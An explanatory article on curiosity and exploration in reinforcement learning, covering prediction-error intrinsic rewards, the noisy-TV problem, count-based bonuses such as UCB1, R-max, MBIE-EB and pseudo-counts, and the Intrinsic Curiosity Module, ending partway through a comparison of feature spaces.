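# Curiosity and exploration driven by world-model prediction error

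## What is curiosity in an artificial agent?

Artificial curiosity is a group of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called reward. A curious agent generates part of its own reward. It has a model that predicts what it will observe next, and it earns reward for reaching situations that the model predicts badly, or for improving the model. Researchers use these methods to help agents find goals that random trial and error would almost never reach, and to let an agent learn about its surroundings before it has a task. The idea dates from around 1990. Its best-known problem, that some things stay unpredictable however long the agent observes them, dates from the same time.

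### The learning loop

Reinforcement learning separates an agent, which learns and makes decisions, from its environment, which the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines as everything outside the agent. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase its total reward. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as a game that runs until a win, a loss or a time limit and then starts again.

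Later rewards usually count for less. The designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) shows how the discount factor γ affects an agent in a short corridor with a reward of 1 at the far end. With γ = 0, only the last step before the goal has value, because the agent ignores everything beyond its next move. With γ = 1, every move in every cell is worth 1, because the agent can always turn round and reach the goal eventually, so the values don't indicate which way to go. With γ = 0.9, the last step is worth 1, the step before it 0.9 and the one before that 0.81, so the agent heads straight for the goal.

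All of this assumes that the agent has received the reward at least once. In many problems the reward is sparse, meaning zero for almost every state and action, and the main difficulty is getting it the first time. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a collection of small diagnostic tests, isolates this problem in a task called Deep Sea. The agent crosses a grid of N by N cells. In each cell, one of two actions moves it left and the other moves it right, and it reaches the reward only if it moves right N times in a row. The action that moves it right differs from cell to cell, so, as *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) points out, the agent cannot reach the reward by repeating a single action.

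An agent that acts at random makes all N choices correctly with probability 1 in 2^N, which is about one in a million episodes for N = 20 and one in a billion for N = 30. The most common remedy is to take the best-known action most of the time and a random one occasionally, which *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) classes as "dithering". Dithering does not help here because only the random moves can bring the agent to the goal before its first success. The expected learning time therefore still grows like 2^N.

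The Deep Sea task is small. A 20 by 20 grid has 400 cells with two actions each, so there are at most 800 combinations to try. Nothing in the task is random, so an agent that remembered which combinations it had tried, and steered each episode towards an untried one, would finish within 800 episodes. This behaviour is called deep exploration. The agent chooses actions for what it may learn several steps later as well as for immediate reward.

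### A second source of reward

In the textbook reinforcement learning loop, as described in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the agent receives its reward from the environment, and a model of that environment is optional. Curiosity methods based on prediction error require a model, because the agent computes its own reward from the model's errors.

The model in question is a world model: a learned model that predicts what the agent will observe next, given what it has seen and what it does. Its prediction error is the distance between the prediction and the actual observation, often squared. Any reward that the agent computes for itself from its own experience, whatever the task, is an intrinsic reward. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, adds a useful restriction: the computation may use only what the agent observes during its lifetime, and no hidden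 facts about the environment. A reward set by the task or its designer, such as a game score, is extrinsic. The usual way to combine them, which *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes as common practice, is a weighted sum:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

The learning algorithm then treats the total like any other reward. Setting β = 0 gives an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, while removing the extrinsic term gives an agent that only explores.

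Adding an intrinsic reward to the task reward changes the problem the agent is solving. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a bonus which never fades can pull the final policy away from the best solution to the task. Suppose the intrinsic reward stays at 0.25 per step forever and β is 0.1. Each step then adds 0.025, which seems negligible next to a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. But with γ = 0.99, an endless stream of 0.025 adds up to 2.5, so the agent does better by never going to the goal. A good intrinsic reward should therefore be large early on and shrink to zero once there is nothing left to learn.

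### Three rooms

The methods in this field differ mainly in what they reward. A toy example illustrates the differences. At each step, an agent chooses one of three rooms to enter. Each room displays a number, which the world model predicts beforehand. The error is the squared difference between the predicted and displayed numbers.

- Room A always shows the same number, and the model already predicts it.
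- Room B shows 0 or 1 according to a fixed rule, which takes about 100 visits to learn.
- Room C shows the result of a fair coin flip, again 0 or 1.

| Average squared error | First visit | After 100 visits | After 10,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Room B | 0.25 | about 0 | 0 |
| Room C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The error of 0.25 in room C is the lowest average any prediction can achieve. If the model predicts p, the error is (1 − p)² when the coin shows 1 and p² when it shows 0, which averages 0.25 + (p − 0.5)². This is smallest at p = 0.5, where the error is 0.25 on every flip. A model that always predicted 1 would average 0.5. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, call the error that remains even in a fully trained model the irreducible noise floor.

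On the first visit, rooms B and C look identical because an untrained model predicts 0.5 and has an error of 0.25 in both. Only the trend in error over many visits separates them, and much of the research on curiosity looks for ways to detect that difference early and with little computation.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The standard terms for the difference between rooms B and C are epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Room B starts out with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and goes away with more experience. Room C has only aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world and remains however much experience the agent gets.

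Whether more experience reduces an agent's uncertainty can depend on where that experience comes from, which matters for exploration because the agent makes that choice. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two places. All the data so far comes from the first place, where the labels are fair coin flips. At the second place, the label equals a hidden bit that never influences anything at the first. The learner has exactly one bit of uncertainty about the label at the second place. A million more observations at the first place would not reduce it, but one observation at the second would remove it. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data the learner can get, and divides epistemic uncertainty into the part that more of the same data removes and the part that only data from elsewhere removes. In the three-room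 world, an agent that spends a year in room C has still learned nothing about room B.

The boundary also depends on the model. Suppose the rule in room B is that 0 and 1 alternate. A model that remembers the last number can learn this perfectly. Without memory, the best it can do is predict 0.5 every time, since half the numbers are 0 and half are 1, so its error stays at 0.25, as in room C. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, notes that the same uncertainty can count as reducible or irreducible depending on the class of models allowed. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) recommends dropping the two-way split altogether, arguing that researchers have given it too many meanings. The split is still useful for a curious agent if "reducible" means "reducible by this model, with data this agent can collect".

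### Where the idea came from

Psychologists studied curiosity long before anyone tried to program it. In the 1960s, Daniel Berlyne treated it as a drive. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) summarizes his view that novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity trigger this drive by creating conflict or uncertainty, which raises arousal. In this view, people seek a moderate level of arousal. When it is too high, they seek information to lower it, and when it is too low, they seek stimulation.

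Later work described this middle ground in terms of knowledge. George Loewenstein proposed in 1994 that curiosity arises when people notice a gap between what they know and what they would like to know. The gap must be neither too small nor too large. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2009 experiment in which people were least curious about a question when they had no clue about the answer or were very confident they knew it.

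Jürgen Schmidhuber turned curiosity into an algorithm in two steps. His own retrospective, Schmidhuber (2010), dates the first to 1990, when he made the agent's intrinsic reward proportional to its world model's prediction error. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) explains the intended dynamics. The reward draws the agent to situations that the model predicts badly. As the model trains on them, its predictions improve, the reward disappears, and the agent gets "bored" and moves on. This is what happens in room B. In room C the reward never disappears. The 1991 paper notes that in an environment with randomness, the controller will settle on the unpredictable parts. Later authors named this the noisy-TV problem.

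The second proposal in the same 1991 paper was to reward the model's improvement, now called learning progress, instead of its error. Schmidhuber wanted the agent to avoid wasting time on parts of the world that the model already predicts well (room A) or where its predictions are unlikely to improve (room C). The agent's reward at each step was the external reward, if any, plus the change in a running estimate of how reliable the model's predictions were. This is the weighted sum from above with β = 1.

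He also tested an agent in a world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic, and measured the model's total squared error on the deterministic ones. With the improvement reward, that error fell up to ten times faster than with random search, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where its model could still get better. Random search is a weak baseline and 100 states is a very small world, so the result shows that the mechanism works but gives little evidence of how well it would do in larger worlds or against stronger methods.

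### Three families

Since then the number of intrinsic rewards has grown considerably. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, put 24 of them into a single agent design and sorted them by what they measure. The grouping is useful, but they present it only as an organising device because some algorithms combine elements of several groups.

A curiosity reward in this narrower sense is based on the world model's prediction error, its uncertainty or its learning progress. In the three-room world, a reward for prediction error alone favours rooms B and C equally at first, then only C once the agent has learned to predict B.

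Entropy is the standard measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. Entropy rewards encourage an agent to spread its visits widely by rewarding it for reaching states that are rare in its past experience, whether or not the model can predict them. Several methods estimate rarity by the distance to the most similar earlier states. An agent that maximises entropy over the three rooms spends a third of its time in each, but the split depends on what counts as a state. If a state is a room together with the number on display, A has one state and B and C have two each. Assuming that B shows both numbers equally often, the agent then spends a fifth of its time in A and two fifths in each of the others.

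Competence rewards measure control: how reliably the agent's choices lead to different outcomes. The classic example is empowerment, which Belikov writes as

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here I is the mutual information, in bits, between the action A and the next state S′ when the agent starts from state s, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. In the middle of an open grid, four moves lead with certainty to four different cells, so empowerment is 2 bits. If every move led to a random cell, it would be 0. In the three-room world, the agent fully controls which room it sees but has no influence on the numbers, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, at every step. A pure competence reward therefore gives it no reason to prefer any room or to learn the rule in B.

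None of these quantities is the same as learning about the world, and the gap can be large even for an agent that maximises its reward perfectly. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves this with a machine whose alarm either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display switched off. Playing shows the agent random digits and colours that respond to the display's buttons according to a rule it already knows. Inspecting is more informative, because an agent that inspected could simulate the display, whereas an agent that played can never be sure that a silent alarm will stay silent.

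By contrast, a bonus for rarely seen observations makes every optimal policy skip the inspection once the run is at least 64 steps long. A reward for surprise does the same at every discount factor below 1, and so does a reward for empowerment, because the buttons control the digits. Viteri and colleagues needed a separate three-state example for a reward based on the entropy of visited states. In that example, every optimal policy moves to an uninformative random state and stays there. They built these worlds to make the rewards fail, and their proofs cover only optimal policies, so an agent still in training may find the evidence by chance.

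## Why reward an agent for visiting what it has seldom seen?

The simplest novelty bonus uses only counts. The agent records how often it has tried each option and gives itself a larger reward for those it has tried less. Counting comes with mathematical guarantees that most other intrinsic rewards lack, even though it looks crude compared with a world model. The argument for these guarantees starts with the problem of choosing among a row of slot machines.

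### Optimism in the face of uncertainty

Each machine pays out between 0 and 1, with an average that the player doesn't know. A player who always picks the machine with the best average so far can write off a good machine after a few unlucky pulls and never return to it. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a rule, UCB1, that prevents this. At each turn the player pulls the machine with the highest value of

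average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of pulls and n is the number of pulls on that machine. Suppose that after 100 pulls one machine has averaged 0.9 over 90 pulls and another has averaged 0.6 over 10. Their scores are 0.90 + 0.32 = 1.22 and 0.60 + 0.96 = 1.56, so the player goes back to the machine that looks worse. If its average stays at 0.6, the player drops it again after about 15 more pulls.

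The added term is the half-width of a confidence interval, so the score is roughly the highest average consistent with the data. Researchers call choosing the machine with the highest score optimism in the face of uncertainty. It works because the chosen machine is close to the best if its interval is narrow, and pulling it narrows the interval if it is wide.

Regret is the expected loss compared with always playing the best machine. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of pulls, and UCB1 achieves that rate. A player who pulls a random machine 10% of the time does much worse in the long run. With two machines whose average rewards are 0.9 and 0.6, the random pulls add 0.015 to regret every turn, or 1,500 over 100,000 turns. UCB1's regret over the same period is at most about 308.

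In the experiments of Auer and colleagues, though, a strategy that made random pulls less often over time almost always performed best when they tuned it to the machines. Its performance fell off quickly when it was poorly tuned. A slightly modified UCB1 came close to the well-tuned strategy in most cases without tuning, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

### From slot machines to larger worlds

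In a world with many states, the agent also has to travel to whatever it wants to try. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) solved this by giving the agent a deliberately false model. Every pair of a state and an action starts out as "unknown", and the model predicts that unknown pairs lead to a fictitious state where every step earns the maximum possible reward. The agent plans the best route through this model and follows it. Once it has tried an action in a given state enough times, it replaces the model's prediction for that pair with the observed frequencies and plans again.

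In the Deep Sea grid, one record per combination would be enough, and R-max would produce the deep exploration that dithering cannot.

The proof relies on the fact that a plan optimal in the false model is either close to optimal in the real world or likely to reach something unknown. The number of unknown combinations is limited, so the agent can spend only limited time on them. Brafman and Tennenholtz showed that R-max gets close to the best average reward within a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states and actions, among other quantities. They assumed that the agent always recognises which state it is in and knows the maximum reward beforehand. They also listed Schmidhuber's 1991 curiosity among earlier methods that had the same optimistic bias but no theoretical justification for it.

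R-max treats an action as completely unknown until it has been tried a set number of times, and as completely known after that. On slot machines, it would pull every machine that many times, even if one was obviously bad after a few pulls. Rao and Whiteson add that R-max performs poorly in practice because it behaves randomly in each state until it has learned enough there.

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the threshold with a bonus that fades gradually. Their algorithm, MBIE-EB, computes the value Q of taking action a in state s as

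Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′) + β/√n(s,a)

Here R̂ is the average reward the agent has received for this action, T̂ is the observed frequency of each next state s′, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and n(s,a) is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state. Since the bonus is part of the value, it also raises the value of every state from which the agent can reach the rarely tried action, so the agent plans towards it even from a distance.

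### Why the square root?

The rate 1/√n comes from the statistics of averages. For n independent samples between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the observed one. At 95% confidence this is about 1.36/√n, which is 0.136 after 100 samples and 0.068 after 400. It takes four times as much data to halve the uncertainty, and a bonus of β/√n shrinks at the same pace. With a large enough β, the agent's estimates almost certainly never fall below the true values, so bad luck can't put it off a good action for good.

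Strehl and Littman proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of optimal at all but a limited number of steps. For S states and A actions, leaving out constants and logarithms, that number is at most of the order of

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

This type of guarantee is called PAC-MDP, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and MDP for Markov decision process, the standard model of a reinforcement learning problem. It does not limit when the poor steps happen, so an agent may behave well for a very long time, then reach a new region and start making mistakes again.

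The numbers are too large to be useful as forecasts. For a 20 by 20 Deep Sea grid with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives about 3 × 10²⁰ poor steps, while 800 episodes of 20 steps come to 16,000. The best lower bound that Strehl and Littman knew of gives about 800,000 for the same values. The guarantee is valuable because of how the bound grows with the number of states. At a fixed discount factor, doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by four, whereas with dithering, adding one row and column to Deep Sea doubles the learning time.

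A faster-fading bonus would waste less time on exploration. *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (Kolter and Ng, 2009) studied a bonus of β/(1 + n) and proved that an agent using it soon performs almost as well as an ideal Bayesian agent, which starts with a probability for every possible world and maximises its expected reward over a fixed horizon. The paper also proved that any bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n rules out the PAC-MDP guarantee, because for every such bonus there is a world in which the agent has a more than 15% chance of staying worse than optimal forever.

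Their proof uses two slot machines. Suppose machine 1 pays 1 with probability 0.75 and otherwise nothing, while machine 2 always pays 0.73, and the agent already knows machine 2's payout. After 100 pulls, machine 1's average payout is 0.70 or lower about 15% of the time. With β = 1, a 1/n bonus raises an estimate of 0.70 to only 0.71, so the agent switches to machine 2. Playing machine 2 teaches it nothing about machine 1, so it never switches back. A 1/√n bonus raises the estimate to 0.80, and the agent keeps playing machine 1.

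The loss in this example is only 0.02 per pull, and an agent with limited time may be right to accept it. Kolter and Ng compared the 1/n bonus with MBIE-EB in a simulation with five states and two actions, using the best value of β for each. The 1/n bonus earned more, though they warned that the test was too small for a serious comparison. The best β was 2.5 for both methods, whereas their theorem required 72 for the 1/n bonus. Such a gap between theoretical and practical values of β is typical of these algorithms.

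### Counting in the three-room world

In the three-room world, the bonus depends only on how often the agent has entered a room. What the room displays makes no difference.

| Visits to a room | Count bonus, any room | Prediction error, room C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | β | 0.25 |
| 4 | β/2 | 0.25 |
| 100 | β/10 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | β/100 | 0.25 |

With β = 0.25, both rewards start at the same level in room C. After 10,000 visits, the count bonus has fallen to 0.0025 while the prediction error hasn't changed, so an agent rewarded by visit counts doesn't stay attracted to the coin flips.

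The bonus also doesn't depend on what the agent could learn. If the bonus is its only reward, the agent always enters the room it has visited least, so it divides its time equally among the three rooms. It needs about 300 steps to make the 100 visits that room B requires, and the other 200 steps go to a room it already knew and a room it can never predict.

The bonus for visiting a room fades, but its sum grows without limit. The first n visits earn about 2β√n in total, so the average per visit goes to zero. Viteri and colleagues proved that the count bonus fails in their alarm world, but their proof covers runs of a fixed length. Over an unlimited run, every policy earns an infinite total and a long-run average of zero, so the bonus no longer favours playing with the display over inspecting the machine.

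Room C is harmless here because the agent counts visits to rooms. If it counted screens instead, and room C showed a fresh pattern of random dots each time, every screen would be new and the agent would earn the full β forever.

### When no frame repeats

Camera images and video games come close to that situation even without random dots. An Atari screen has 210 by 160 pixels, and a car that moves by one pixel produces a frame the agent has never seen. Almost every count is zero, so the agent can't tell a new part of the game from a trivial variation on an old one.

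To get around this, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, derived a pseudo-count from a density model. Such a model learns how probable each frame is, given the frames so far, without predicting which frame follows which. Let ρ be the probability it assigns to a frame, and ρ′ the probability it assigns to the same frame after training on it once more. If the model were a simple table of counts, with N̂ occurrences of this frame out of n̂ in total, these would be

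ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

Bellemare and colleagues treat N̂ and n̂ as unknowns and solve for them. Substituting N̂ = ρn̂ into the second equation gives n̂ = (1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ), and therefore

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If a model gives a frame probability ρ = 0.02 before training on it and ρ′ = 0.03 afterwards, the pseudo-count is 0.02 × 0.97/0.01 = 1.94. The frame counts as seen about twice, and its bonus is 0.72β. If training raises the probability of another frame from 0.02 to only 0.0202, that frame's pseudo-count is about 98 and its bonus is 0.10β. The first frame earns a larger bonus because training on it changes the model's prediction more. When the probabilities come from an actual table of counts, the formula returns the ordinary count. When the model generalises across similar frames, the counts are spread across them too.

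The formula only works if seeing a frame never lowers the probability the density model gives it. Otherwise the pseudo-count becomes negative. The model must also learn more slowly as its data accumulate, a condition that *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) emphasises. If each update instead moved the latest frame's probability 1% of the way towards 1, however much data the model had already seen, then N̂ would equal 99ρ, and the pseudo-count couldn't exceed 99 even after a million visits.

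Bellemare and colleagues checked their pseudo-counts on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The agent alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking up for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in line with the real number of visits. But pseudo-counts are better for ranking states by familiarity than for measuring how often the agent has visited them. The pseudo-count for the top was only a fraction of the real number, and its ratio to the pseudo-count for the starting position didn't match the real ratio of 1,285 visits to about 140,000.

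### The link to information gain

Pseudo-counts also connect counting with learning. Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs, in this case its beliefs about which density model is correct. It is usually hard to compute, but the rise in log-probability, ln ρ′ − ln ρ, is easy. Bellemare and colleagues call this rise the prediction gain and proved, for a weighted mixture of density models that satisfy the first condition above, that

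information gain ≤ prediction gain ≤ 1/N̂

and that the prediction gain is also at most 1/√N̂. For the frame with ρ = 0.02 and ρ′ = 0.03, the prediction gain is 0.41, 1/N̂ is 0.52 and 1/√N̂ is 0.72.

A bonus of 1/√N̂ is therefore never smaller than the information gain, and Bellemare and colleagues conclude that it makes the agent explore at least as much. A large bonus doesn't mean that the agent learned much, because the bonus is only an upper bound on the information gain. The information is also about which frames are common, not about what an action will do. The first inequality also implies that a reward equal to the immediate information gain shrinks at least as fast as 1/n in a world with countable states. By Kolter and Ng's result, this is too fast for the PAC-MDP guarantee.

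### Montezuma's Revenge

The most striking test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps and rarely scores. Most earlier agents averaged close to zero points. Bellemare and colleagues added a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01) to the game score, where N̂ is the frame's pseudo-count. The bonus was 0.5 for a completely new frame and about 0.05 for a frame with a pseudo-count of 1. After 50 million frames, their agent consistently travelled through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. One run reached 6,600 points by 100 million frames, more than any previously published agent.

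The learning algorithm also contributed to this result. The agent used DQN, which learns the value of each action, with a modification that improved results with and without the bonus. Bellemare and colleagues also added the bonus to A3C, which learns a policy and a value estimate separately. With the bonus, the number of games out of 60 in which A3C failed to beat random play by at least 50% fell from 15 to 10. On Montezuma's Revenge, however, a later comparison in *#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, 2016) lists an average score of 3,439 for the DQN version and only 142 for the A3C version. The same kind of bonus can therefore lead to very different scores with different learning algorithms.

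Tang and colleagues also point out that a typical deep learning agent receives a count bonus only after it has reached a new state, so it still has to get there by chance the first time. R-max and MBIE-EB avoid this by planning towards actions they have never tried.

### Counting with hash codes

Tang and colleagues' own method counts visits without a density model. It treats a frame as a list of numbers, multiplies it by a fixed random matrix, and keeps only the sign of each result. With 16 rows in the matrix, every frame gets one of 65,536 codes. Similar frames tend to share a code, and the agent counts how often each code has appeared. More rows separate frames more finely, but with too many rows hardly any code repeats.

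The results depended on what the method hashed. The table shows average scores after 50 million steps. All the hashing agents used TRPO, the same learning algorithm as the agent without a bonus.

| Agent | Freeway | Frostbite | Venture | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 16.5 | 2,869 | 121 | 0 |
| Hash of raw pixels | 31.6 | 4,683 | 263 | 0 |
| Hash of learned features | 33.5 | 5,214 | 445 | 75 |
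| Hash of hand-designed features | 28.4 | 3,150 | 616 | 238 |
| Pseudo-counts with DQN | 29.2 | 1,450 | 369 | 3,439 |

The hashing agent outperformed the agent without a bonus in most of these cases and needed little extra computation, but it barely made progress on Montezuma's Revenge. It also reached the goal in all four simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, which the agent without a bonus never did.

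### Counts at a larger scale

Both methods need a way to judge which states are similar, and this quickly gets harder as states gain dimensions. *SUN* (2026) estimates a count as the number of earlier states within a fixed radius. In spaces with two or three dimensions, performance hardly changed as long as the radius was at least 0.1. In an eight-dimensional version of the Lunar Lander task, only the largest radius, 0.5, was adequate. Halving the radius divides the neighbourhood's volume by 4 in two dimensions and by 256 in eight, so in eight dimensions almost every state soon has a count of one as the radius shrinks.

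One alternative estimates visit counts from the successor representation, which the agent learns anyway. This representation records how often the agent can expect to visit each state from its current one, and its overall size reflects visit counts while the agent is still learning it. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a bonus based on this size raised the total reward in RiverSwim, a small standard test, from 25,000 to 1.2 million. The average also rose in a second test, SixArms, but the confidence interval was wider than the average. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes that density models have outperformed this approach in tasks that require deep exploration.

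Coin-flip networks, which Lobel and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimate visit counts from random labels that the agent generates. At every visit to a state, the agent gives the state a random label of +1 or −1 and trains a network to predict the labels. Because the labels are unpredictable, the network's best output is the average of those the state has received. After two visits, that average is 1, 0 or −1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its mean square is 1/2. After n visits, the mean square is 1/n. The size of the output therefore provides the 1/√n bonus without a table or a density model. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) explains that any random labels with mean 0 and variance 1 would work.

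Researchers now use these techniques to train language models, where the "state" is a prompt and its response, and exact repeats are rare. *CDE* (2025) hashes the model's internal representation of a response, much as Tang and colleagues hashed frames, and adds a bonus of β/√n to the task reward. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses coin-flip networks instead, because different responses can get the same hash code. It also rejects random network distillation, a popular stand-in for counts, because its reward has not been proven to equal a count. *Count Counts* (2025) also builds on coin-flip networks and considers density models too slow and computationally demanding for this purpose.

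*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) regards plain counting as unsuited to such large spaces and uses an elliptic bonus, which replaces the count with a measure of direction. If φ is the list of features that describes a state, the bonus is

√(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

where Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over everything the agent has seen, usually with a small constant added so that the inverse exists. If every state had a feature of its own, Λ would simply hold the visit counts and the bonus would be 1/√n. When states share features, each visit also lowers the bonus of similar states. *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise computes an optimistic bonus for continuous spaces from a formula, so the agent doesn't have to train an extra network.

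Counts can also keep an agent away from what it has seldom seen. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. Optimism would draw it to the actions it has the least evidence about, and it couldn't try them to find out if it was wrong. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that reverse the bonus and penalise actions with low pseudo-counts.

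## What should a curious agent try to predict?

A visit count takes no account of how well the agent can predict what it sees, whereas Schmidhuber's 1990 reward depends on nothing else. For an observation x, an action a and a world model f, it is

r = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − xₜ₊₁‖²

In the three-room world the display is a single number, so the agent has no choice about what to predict. A camera image has thousands of numbers, and the formula adds up their squared errors with equal weight.

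### The trouble with pixels

Suppose an agent's reward is its total squared error in predicting the pixels of a 42 by 42 frame. A door it has never opened covers 20 pixels. Leaves outside a window cover another 400, each of which switches unpredictably between dark (0) and light (1). A model that predicts 0.5 for all of these pixels has an error of 20 × 0.25 = 5 on the door and 400 × 0.25 = 100 on the leaves. The door therefore provides less than 5% of the reward, and none once the model has learned how it opens. The leaves still provide a reward of 100 at every step.

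The leaves example comes from *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, by Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017). They doubt that an agent should predict pixels even if it could do so well. In practice it can't, and its many small errors on irrelevant details add up.

The usual remedy is to encode each observation as a shorter list of numbers, φ(x), and to measure the error in this feature space:

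r = ‖f(φ(xₜ), aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

The agent can be curious only about what the encoder φ preserves, and φ can discard too much. If φ gave every frame the same features, the model would predict them perfectly and the agent would receive no curiosity reward anywhere.

### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Some changes in an observation are under the agent's control. Others are outside its control but can still affect it, such as a car that someone else drives. The leaves are neither. Pathak and colleagues wanted features that cover everything except changes like the leaves, and their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) learns them by guessing the agent's own actions:

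1. An encoder turns each observation, a stack of four small greyscale frames, into 288 features.
2. An inverse model takes the features from before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. Its mistakes train the encoder.
3. A forward model takes the features from before the step, together with the action, and predicts the features after it.
4. The agent's intrinsic reward is the forward model's squared error, multiplied by a constant.

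Both models train together on the loss 0.8 × inverse loss + 0.2 × forward loss. Constant features would make the forward loss zero, but the inverse model couldn't use them to predict the agent's action. The leaves move the same way whatever the agent does, so encoding them doesn't help the inverse model, and training doesn't push the encoder to keep them.

This filter can also remove information the agent could learn from. Suppose each room in the three-room world has its own wall colour. The agent's action is its choice of room, and the colour alone reveals it, so the encoder can drop the number on display. The reward then falls to zero in room C, as intended, but also in room B, where there was a rule to learn. The encoder can likewise drop other people's cars, which could hit the agent, because seeing one rarely helps to infer what the agent just did.

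Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in a nine-room 3-D maze in VizDoom, an environment based on the game Doom. The agent received a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. They compared ICM with plain A3C and with a version of ICM that predicted pixels, and they varied how far from the vest the agent started.

| Starting point | No curiosity | Pixel error | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 17 places across the map | learns slowly | learns, but less well than ICM | learns fast |
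| 270 steps away | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| 350 steps away | never succeeds | never succeeds | perfect score in 66% of runs |

Each method had three runs, so 66% means two of them. Pixel prediction did about as well as ICM when the agent started 270 steps from the vest. Pathak and colleagues attribute this to the fixed starting room, where the agent kept seeing the same wall textures and the model could learn to predict them. They then replaced 40% of the image with white noise in the 270-step task. ICM still got a perfect score, while pixel prediction struggled. When they used random numbers as the intrinsic reward instead, no agent reached the vest, so ICM doesn't help merely by disturbing the policy.

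The inverse model is designed to filter out white noise that the agent's actions don't affect. Noise that the agent can trigger is harder to filter out, as a later experiment showed using a maze with a television the agent could control.

In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on curiosity alone crossed more than 30% of the first level. It couldn't get past a pit 38% of the way through, which takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. Some of what it learned transferred to later levels. After further curiosity-only training on the second level, it covered an average distance of 466, compared with 400 for an agent trained from scratch on that level for the same amount of time. On the third level, its unchanged policy covered 319, but further training reduced this to 98. Pathak and colleagues attribute the drop to a point the agent kept reaching but couldn't pass. Everything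 before that point was already predictable, so the reward almost disappeared and the policy slowly degenerated.

### Four feature spaces in 54 environments

Results from two games aren't enough to show which features work best in general. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested curious agents in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two 3-D mazes. In the main comparison, the agents received no extrinsic reward, and the game score was used only for evaluation.

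Burda and colleagues' agents also received no signal that an episode had ended. Such a signal can reveal the task. In the game Breakout, for example, an agent that earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive gets a high score without any curiosity. Burda and colleagues instead treated death as an ordinary transition back to the start of the game. Agents still learned to avoid dying, because the start is familiar and so produces little prediction error.

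The study proposed three criteria for a good feature space. It should be compact, so that the forward model has little to predict, and sufficient, so that it keeps everything important. It should also be stable, because an encoder that is still learning gives the same frame different features over time, and this change causes some of the prediction error.

| Features | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
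|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | no | yes | yes |
| Random features | maybe | maybe | yes |
| Variational autoencoder | yes | yes | no |
| Inverse dynamics, as in ICM | yes | maybe | no |

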